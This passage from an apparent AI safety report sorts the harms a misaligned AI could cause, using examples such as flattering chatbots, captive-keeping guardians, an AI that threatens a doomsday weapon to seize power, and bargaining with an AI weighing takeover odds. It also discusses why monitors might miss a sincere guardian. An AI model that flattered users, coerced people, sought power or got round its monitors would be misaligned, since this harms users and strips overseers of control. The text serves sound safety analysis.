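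Flattering chatbots can involve a smaller bargain of the same kind. A user who has quarreled with a friend hears that they were right, the chatbot gets a good rating, and the company keeps a customer. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, approval made people less willing to apologize, so what satisfies everyone else may hurt the friend. Unlike Bob, the user may also lose out, if the friendship ends. If the company knew this and kept the flattery because it raised ratings, much of the fault would lie in its indifference, whatever attitude the chatbot had.

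### Crossing attitude with the role of harm

The table sorts examples by the AI's attitude to the people it harms and by the role of the harm. Most of the examples are based on scenarios from Turchin and Denkenberger.

| Attitude | Terminal harm | Instrumental harm | Incidental harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | An AI built to torture people does so | The same AI kills people who might stop it, although it then has fewer people to torture | Fumes from its machinery shorten its victims' lives |
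| Indifference | Empty | An AI enslaves people to build its first factories | An AI's Dyson sphere leaves the Earth in the cold |
| Misguided benevolence | Empty | An AI that wants people to be happy threatens them with a doomsday weapon to gain power | An AI protects individuals in ways that destroy the small groups they belong to |

Turchin and Denkenberger, drawing on earlier work by Carl Shulman, say that a benevolent AI might threaten to use a doomsday weapon even if there were a 99% chance that it would have to do so and exterminate humanity. Suppose the AI values the future it could build at *V* and the loss from extinction at *L*. The threat is worth making if 0.01*V* is greater than 0.99*L*, so *V* must be more than 99 times *L*. The ratio could easily be that high for an AI that weighed trillions of happy future people against the eight billion or so now alive.

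The cell for malice and incidental harm has an example only because this AI values one kind of harm, suffering, and gains nothing from its victims' early deaths. An AI that valued every kind of harm to everyone would count the effects of the fumes as a success, so none of the harm it did would be merely a side effect.

Indifference can't produce terminal harm, because an AI whose final goal doesn't refer to people can't value hurting them for its own sake. An AI that was indifferent to most people but wanted to hurt a few would be malicious toward those few.

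The cell for misguided benevolence and terminal harm is empty because an AI that wanted harm for its own sake would be malicious. The captivity that one guardian AI counts as safety and the drugged state that Soares's AI counts as happiness nearly belong there. The harm central to these AIs' goals fits none of the table's three columns, although both AIs fit easily into its bottom row.

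## Whether the three-way split needs a fourth category

The table lists the answers to the three questions from the earlier sections. Some cases have two rows because a small change in the goal changed the answers.

| Case | Is the goal about people? | Could the AI be content with nobody harmed? | What role does the harm play? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness AI that accepts tiny smiling faces | No, once faces are enough | Yes | Side effect, or a means of self-protection |
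| Happiness AI that uses electrodes or opiates | Yes | In principle, but a maximizer would abandon that state for more pleasure | Part of the state it aims at |
| Guardian that counts injuries | Mostly | Yes, in a safe enough world | Means |
| Guardian that defines safety as supervision | Yes | No | Part of the state it aims at |
| GPT-4o after the April 2025 update | Only if it had a goal of winning approval | Yes, if it had that goal | Mostly a side effect |
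| Chatbots trained on simulated users' ratings | Only if they learned to want approval | Often | Side effect or means, depending on the setting |
| Feeds and companion apps that maximize engagement | In a thin sense | Yes, if harmless content held attention as well | Means or side effect, and part of the aim at the extreme |
| AI that keeps people alive in a shelter | Yes | Yes | Side effect |
| AI that keeps people but edits them | Yes | Only if people wanted the edits | Part of the state it aims at |
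| MisconfiguredMinds | Yes, or about minds like ours | Yes, if healthy minds count as happy | Side effect, or part of the state it aims at |
| SignFlip | Yes | No | Terminal |

These goals seem to resemble terminal harm because they are about people, and to resemble instrumental and incidental harm because the AI could achieve them without hurting anyone. With some qualifications, that pattern holds in seven of the eleven rows. The tiny faces case doesn't fit because the machine can achieve its goal without people. The supervising guardian, the editing AI and SignFlip don't fit because they can't achieve their goals without harm. The pattern is also less certain for GPT-4o, the trained chatbots and the engagement systems, since they may have no goal about people.

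Asking whether an AI could be content with nobody harmed mixes two questions: whether the state it wants can exist without harm, and whether the AI would mind if it did.

Suppose that people's welfare is 100 − 4*x*, where *x* is the number of hours a day they spend under supervision. A guardian whose score is *x* will choose 24 hours, which leaves welfare at 4. An AI with a reversed goal, whose score is minus people's welfare, will also choose 24 hours if supervision is all it controls. Now suppose a drug makes supervision harmless, so that welfare stays at 100. The guardian still scores 24 and has no objection to the drug. The other AI's score falls from −4 to −100, so it would destroy the drug if it could.

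Every AI in the table that has a goal would accept the drug, or something equivalent, except the one in SignFlip. An AI that wants only energy would accept it too. The test therefore separates malice from everything else, but it doesn't separate distorted concern from indifference. A new category would have to make that second distinction.

### Widening "terminal"

One could keep three categories and let "terminal" cover any final goal about people that harms them when fulfilled. The final goal of Soares's happiness AI is to keep people in the drugged state. It isn't using its prisoners as a means to something else, so it will never be finished with them. Nor is it harming them through carelessness, so it won't stop when somebody points out a less harmful method. For the prisoners, there is little difference between this AI and a sadistic one, because in both cases the harm lasts as long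 as the AI keeps its goal and its power.

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research use a single heading for AIs that want to kill people and AIs that want to do something to them that amounts to killing. This grouping fits his view that the weak motive that might save people from industrial expansion would do little to stop an AI that actively wanted to kill or remake them.

The wider definition covers too many cases. Yudkowsky and Soares imagined an AI that grants people's wishes, which lets careless people ruin their lives. Its final goal is about people, and fulfilling that goal harms them, so the harm would count as terminal. Yet the AI would have granted a harmless wish just as readily, and nobody would attribute a torturer's motives to it.

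Widening the term also obscures what went wrong in each case. The supervising guardian has a false idea of what is good for people, and correcting it would help. The AI in SignFlip has a perfect description of human values but pursues the opposite, so teaching it more about what people value would only make it more dangerous.

### Treating each harm separately

One could instead classify each harm separately, without classifying the AI. By the counterfactual test, the happiness AI imprisons people as a means to its goal, and their lost careers and friendships are a side effect. If this answer sounds too mild, the problem may be how readers interpret it.

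The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example of how disapproval can distort judgments about intention. One person diverts a runaway trolley to save a rare wildflower, and another diverts one to save five people. Each kills a track worker. Neither death helps carry out the plan, so a reader who says that the first death was intended and the second only foreseen is judging by disapproval. People who won't call the prisoners' ruined lives a side effect may be making the same mistake, calling the harm intended because they find it appalling.

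Philosophers have described such cases in a way that supports this view. Delaney's *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* reports a common concern that what looks like an intended bad effect is often an intended neutral effect closely connected to a bad effect that the agent merely foresees. The happiness AI would be an example. It intends a certain pattern of activity in people's brains, which is neutral under that description, and merely foresees the bad effect.

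This approach works well for existing systems. It gives usable answers for GPT-4o, the trained chatbots and the feed, and it can assign different roles to different harms from the same system. It also doesn't require a theory of the AI's attitude.

But redescription is too easy, since a terror bomber could also claim that he only needs the civilians to look dead until the enemy surrenders, and that their deaths are a side effect. If that defense fails for him, it is hard to see why it should work for the AI.

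A more practical objection is that the word "incidental" normally leads people to expect a harmless alternative. When harm is a side effect, the system can usually reach its goal some other way, and people can hope to find that way and offer it. A guardian that defines safety as supervision has no such alternative, however safe the world becomes. Someone who classified the captivity as incidental would keep looking for an option that the goal rules out.

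### Harm that is part of the goal

This failed prediction is the best argument for a fourth category. A cause is separate from its effect, so we can at least imagine the cause without the effect. Other connections are closer. Captivity consists of being locked up, so locking someone up doesn't cause their captivity the way smoking causes cancer. *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* uses this contrast between causal and constitutive relations to explain when a harm is too close to what an agent intends to count as merely foreseen.

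Applied to AI, the category would need three conditions:

1. The AI values some state for its own sake.
2. That state can't exist without the harm, whatever method the AI uses to bring it about.
3. The AI would value the state just as much if it were harmless.

The third condition excludes SignFlip. The second excludes the guardian that counts injuries, since a safe enough world would satisfy that guardian without locks. The supervising guardian meets all three conditions, and so does an AI that wants people to have no capacity for loneliness.

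The electrodes case is hard to classify without knowing how the AI's measure is defined. If constant bliss leaves no capacity for choice only because of how human brains happen to work, the connection is causal, and an engineer might one day design a device that preserves both the bliss and the capacity. If the measure counts any moment spent on something other than pleasure as a loss, the connection is constitutive, and no device will help. The category also depends on the claim that such a state is harmful at all, which hedonists dispute.

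A larger difficulty is that the category includes goals that aren't about people. Imagine an AI that wants every carbon atom on Earth to be part of a diamond. Human bodies contain carbon, so its goal can't be achieved while anyone is alive. The AI is as indifferent to people as the paperclip maximizer, and it would be satisfied if they could somehow live without carbon. Yet it meets all three conditions, so the fourth category would group it with the guardian, whose goal requires living people.

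### Asking how people figure in the goal

The diamond-maker example suggests that the three labels are sound but describe only the role of harm. A full description of a dangerous AI would also have to include whether its goal refers to people at all.

One precedent is Warren Quinn's revision of double effect, which focuses on how the agent involves the victims rather than on the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn held that harming people by involving them isn't always wrong, but that it needs a greater benefit to justify it than harming them as a side effect.

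Quinn's distinction has to be sharper for AI, because an AI's plan can involve people even when its goal does not. For example, an AI might rewire people only to avoid being switched off.

This dimension can be applied without judging whether the AI means well, unlike the split into malice, indifference and misguided benevolence, so no one has to call a feed benevolent. The older labels also keep their meanings, which matters to anyone reading documents written before the change.

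Recording whether an AI's goal is about people, as well as the type of harm it causes, still doesn't separate some importantly different cases. Suppose one AI keeps people in a shelter while it boils the oceans, and another edits people to suit its tastes. Both have a goal about people. If the only labels for harm are terminal, instrumental and incidental, a strict application of the counterfactual test makes both the loss of the oceans and the loss of the edited capacities incidental. But the first AI could leave the oceans alone and still get everything it wants for people, whereas the second can't get what it wants without changing people. Adding a fourth category instead has a similar problem, because it doesn't separate the guardian from the diamond-maker.

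Using both does.

| Role of the harm | The goal doesn't refer to people | The goal refers to people |
|---|---|---|
| Means | An energy-seeking AI kills people who might switch it off | A guardian locks people in because free people get hurt |
| Side effect | An energy-seeking AI boils the oceans | An AI that keeps people alive in a shelter boils the oceans |
| Part of the state aimed at | A diamond-maker needs the carbon in human bodies | A guardian counts only supervised people as safe |
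| Wanted as harm | Impossible | SignFlip |

In this report, distorted concern covers every cell in the right-hand column except the last. Most of it can be classified using only the second dimension. The fourth label is useful in only one row, and few cases certainly belong there. Adding that row makes the typology somewhat less simple and requires deciding what counts as harm before filling it in.

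### Edited people, a reversed sign and a feed

Suppose an AI edits people so that they can't be sad. If it wants there to be no sadness, the editing is a means, because it would not edit people who were certain never to be sad anyway. If it wants people to be incapable of sadness, the lost capacity is itself the goal. The editing would look the same in both cases, so observers could tell the two AIs apart only by finding people who were reliably cheerful without editing and seeing whether the AI left them alone.

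Both versions are terminal under the wider definition of "terminal", so that definition doesn't distinguish them. Classifying each harm separately works easily for the first version. In the second, it works for the consequences of the surgery, such as people failing to grieve for their friends or to take warnings seriously, but there is no good label for the surgery's main result. The second dimension shows that the AI cares what people are like, which explains why it didn't get rid of them.

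None of the four settles how bad the result is. A person with severe depression might ask for the operation. A comment in the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* describes a possible AI that has strong opinions about human society and transforms it in a way "about as bad by our lights as being murdered". The qualifier "by our lights" matters because the people who come out of the transformation may see nothing wrong with it. Greenblatt's widened definition of death also depends on what people would have thought beforehand.

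All four positions can call the harm in SignFlip terminal, but a reversed sign is harder to classify if the reversed goal was only a proxy. An AI told to maximize smiles, with the sign flipped, would minimize smiles. It might frighten people or paralyze their faces, but a population of serious, flourishing adults would fully satisfy its goal. By the test with the drug, this AI isn't malicious. For a sign flip to produce an AI that wants harm, the original goal must have accurately described people's good, which is Tomasik's point that precision makes the error worse. Anyone who classified systems by the kind of mistake that produced them would group the smile minimizer with the AI in SignFlip and expect far too much cruelty from the smile minimizer.

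It is also unclear whether the feed has a goal to classify. It ranks posts by a formula. It doesn't plan, and it would not look for a new way to provoke replies if its engineers removed the old one. Experts disagree about whether to attribute goals even to much more capable systems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes a category for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. Some respondents objected to the wording. One attributed the harm to "human values imprinted into the model, not because AI has its own goals." Another chose to say that a system pursues a goal whenever it carries out harmful actions that people didn't intend, even if the goal arose quite differently from a person's.

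Using "goal" this loosely makes the feed classifiable, but it also gives final goals to almost any program with a formula. Widening "terminal" would then make a badly tuned ranking count as terminal harm, and adding a fourth category has the same problem. Treating each harm separately works best here because it can set aside the feed's goal and use the company's instead. A limited version of the second dimension still works, because one can ask whether and how people are represented in the formula without assuming that the feed wants anything. In X's feed, they are represented as likes and replies, and the reader's anger is left out.

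### Intent to kill, and lessons from real incidents

Other classifications avoid these puzzles by using a different criterion. In their decision tree, Critch and Tsimerman first ask whether an intent to kill led to the deaths of all or almost all humans. If not, the event is unintentional. If so, they classify it by whether the intent was that of states, institutions, individuals or AI. These five classes cover every such event, and they do not overlap because each event goes in the first class it fits. An intent to kill only some people is enough if nearly everyone dies as a result. This rule is modeled on the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a murderer is also responsible for unintended victims.

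The tree has no category for people who survive in a bad state. The paper's own story of AI-led extermination contains an example. A social media company's AI, built to produce engaging content, gets hold of a more general system, and the two take control of the world's robots. After a war, the remaining humans live under the AIs' rule. Their lives are pleasant and entertaining, and many fall in love with AI systems designed to placate them. Later the AIs build an economy that doesn't need people and harvest the humans for material and fuel.

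Without that last step, the tree would have nothing to classify in the story, even though the survivors were already captives who had lost any say in their future. The tree also would not cover a guardian that prevented births to prevent injuries. Critch and Tsimerman left out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent, and they apologize in case the omission is a moral failing.

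These limits of scope are reasonable for a paper meant to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki cover more by including permanent disempowerment, which can occur even if people survive and prosper materially. A world run by Williamson's humanoids fits that description well. But Sienicki and Sienicki classify outcomes, so they would count that world as the same kind of catastrophe as one run by an indifferent AI that kept people comfortable for some other purpose.

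In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025), of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), derived six mechanisms from more than 200 reports in the AI Incident Database and then checked them on a random sample of 200. Three involve people who intend harm: systems designed to do harm, misuse by users, and attacks on AI systems. The others are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", which occurs when a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where it is deployed. AI failures were the most common, with 89 incidents in the sample.

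A feed that works as designed and makes its readers angrier is a clear candidate for integration harm. Hoffmann gives a similar example, in which an audit found that Amazon's search engine ranked products with vaccine misinformation above accurate ones, and that people who interacted with such products were recommended more of them. The algorithms were supposed to promote popular and relevant products. GPT-4o's flattery would more naturally count as an AI failure, since OpenAI didn't expect it.

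This scheme attributes intent only to people, so nobody has to decide whether a feed has goals, but judging the company's intent is still difficult. Hoffmann writes that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm in the middle, and that outsiders rarely have the information to place a company on it. She assumes harm was unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. If a company knew its feed made people miserable and kept the formula, the harm would therefore be classified as integration harm until evidence of that knowledge, such as internal surveys, became public.

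Some of the harms in this report would not appear in the database at all, because it records separate incidents, mostly from news coverage. Hoffmann notes that the effects of AI companions on human relationships rarely occur as separate incidents. She also suspects that integration harm is underrepresented because it is less spectacular than misuse. We can therefore infer little about how common distorted concern is from the small number of recorded cases.

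Her scheme wouldn't help much in comparing Soares's two AIs, because both would behave in ways their developers didn't expect and so would count as AI failures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) wouldn't help much either. It divides risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic effects according to who or what is mainly responsible, and both AIs would fall under misalignment. It also acknowledges that many real risks are hard to categorize clearly.

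### What a new category would change

Classifications like these are meant to help people decide where to intervene, so a fourth label should help with that too. The table shows what to expect from a powerful AI for each role of harm. It assumes that one motive dominates, which may not be true of any real system.

| Role of the harm | Who is likely to survive | Warning sign | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
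| Means | People who pose no threat and have nothing the AI needs | Harm rises when people can interfere and falls when the AI is secure | Removing the conflict of interest |
| Side effect | People whom the AI can spare cheaply, if it has any reason to | Harm follows the AI's use of land, energy or attention | A harmless route to the same goal, or a small motive to spare people |
| Part of the state aimed at | Many people, if the goal is about them, but in the state the AI wants | The AI protects people from every danger except one | Correcting the goal |
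| Wanted as harm | Possibly many, as victims | The AI gives something up to make people worse off | Correcting the goal, or stopping the AI by any means available |

The warning sign in the third row is a contrast between how an AI treats side effects and how it treats captivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that agents who regret causing a harm can be expected to avoid it or keep it small. A supervising guardian would do this with ordinary side effects by softening the floors, curing diseases and arranging visits. But it would not try to reduce the captivity, even when an observer could find no downside for it in a release. An indifferent AI would not show this contrast, because it would not be trying to spare people anything. User ratings would not help, for the reasons given earlier.

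An estimate of how many people survive could improve while the outlook became worse. Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that AIs that picked up preferences about people from training could lead to universes somewhat worse than empty ones from a longtermist perspective, which gives great weight to the far future. He added that this would probably be much less bad than suffering that an AI had optimized.

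The remedies differ most clearly where people hope to bargain with AIs. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill recommends training AIs to be very risk-averse, paying them for their work and creating institutions that let people make credible contracts with them.

Suppose an AI thinks it has a 30% chance of taking over and would get nothing if it failed. It would then do better to accept any reliable offer of more than 30% of what it wants than to rebel. If it wants energy and values each unit equally, people could offer it 31% of the energy within reach, which would be a large loss but one they could live with. If it wants people on electrodes and values each person equally, they would have to offer it 31% of the population. Trade can't remove this conflict, because the AI wants only what people can't give up. A few volunteers might accept, and the AI might settle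 for newly created minds, but nobody could count on either.

An AI that wants approval falls between the two. In the Redwood Research proposal that developers satisfy AIs' easily met preferences, Mallen lists approval, reward and continued existence as examples. Approval is plausibly easy to satisfy if honest work earns it as easily as flattery does, but not if the AI's idea of approval is a brain that is incapable of disapproving.

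Correcting the goal is harder than it sounds. In *Happiness maximizer*, Yudkowsky traces successive proposals from smiling faces to pleasure, then happiness, and finally doing what the programmers mean. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares imagine an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty. It would repeat the same best day forever. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers who could get everything else right would be unlikely to leave out novelty, but the example shows how much damage one omission could do.

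### If the remedies are the same

The strongest objection to any new category is that it might not change what anyone does, even if most of this is right. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* groups risks by the mitigations they need. It separates misuse from misalignment because defending against a hostile person differs from defending against a hostile AI. It doesn't divide misalignment by motive, so a model that has learned in training to "honestly believe" that some harmful action is good counts as misaligned, as does one that lies to its overseers.

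The defenses are general as well. Developers try to train the model under better oversight. In case that fails, they also monitor what it does and limit what it can reach, as a company would with an untrusted insider. These limits work equally well against the supervising guardian and the energy-seeking AI. Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic but reach a similar conclusion. They consider it far more important that an AI let people modify it once they notice a mistake than that its first goal be right. Such an AI would be safer whatever was wrong with it, but they expect its willingness to be modified to be hard to preserve as it becomes more capable.

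For existing products, the objection is largely right. OpenAI could withdraw its April 2025 update without knowing whether the model had a goal. X could reduce the weight on replies without deciding whether a reader's anger is a means or a side effect. It would help more to know who can act, and Hoffmann's mechanisms are meant for identifying that. She recommends consulting the people a system will affect before deploying it, which is a sensible response to integration harm under any theory of the system's goals.

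Even so, general defenses can fail in particular ways. Better oversight won't protect against flattery if it means asking more users whether they are satisfied. Monitors that look for deception or hostility may find neither in a guardian that explains its rules politely and believes in them. Similarly, Hoffmann separates designed harm from misuse, though they often look alike from outside, because designed harm calls for action against a developer and misuse calls for action against a user.

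A fourth category would matter most when developers are deciding, before they build a powerful AI, whether to give it a slight concern for people. If they expect the AI to be indifferent otherwise, adding that concern looks like an easy precaution. If they expect the concern to be distorted, adding it could be what leads the AI to keep people in a condition they would never have chosen. A developer who had only the terms "terminal", "instrumental" and "incidental" could describe both outcomes, but might not think to ask which one the precaution would produce.
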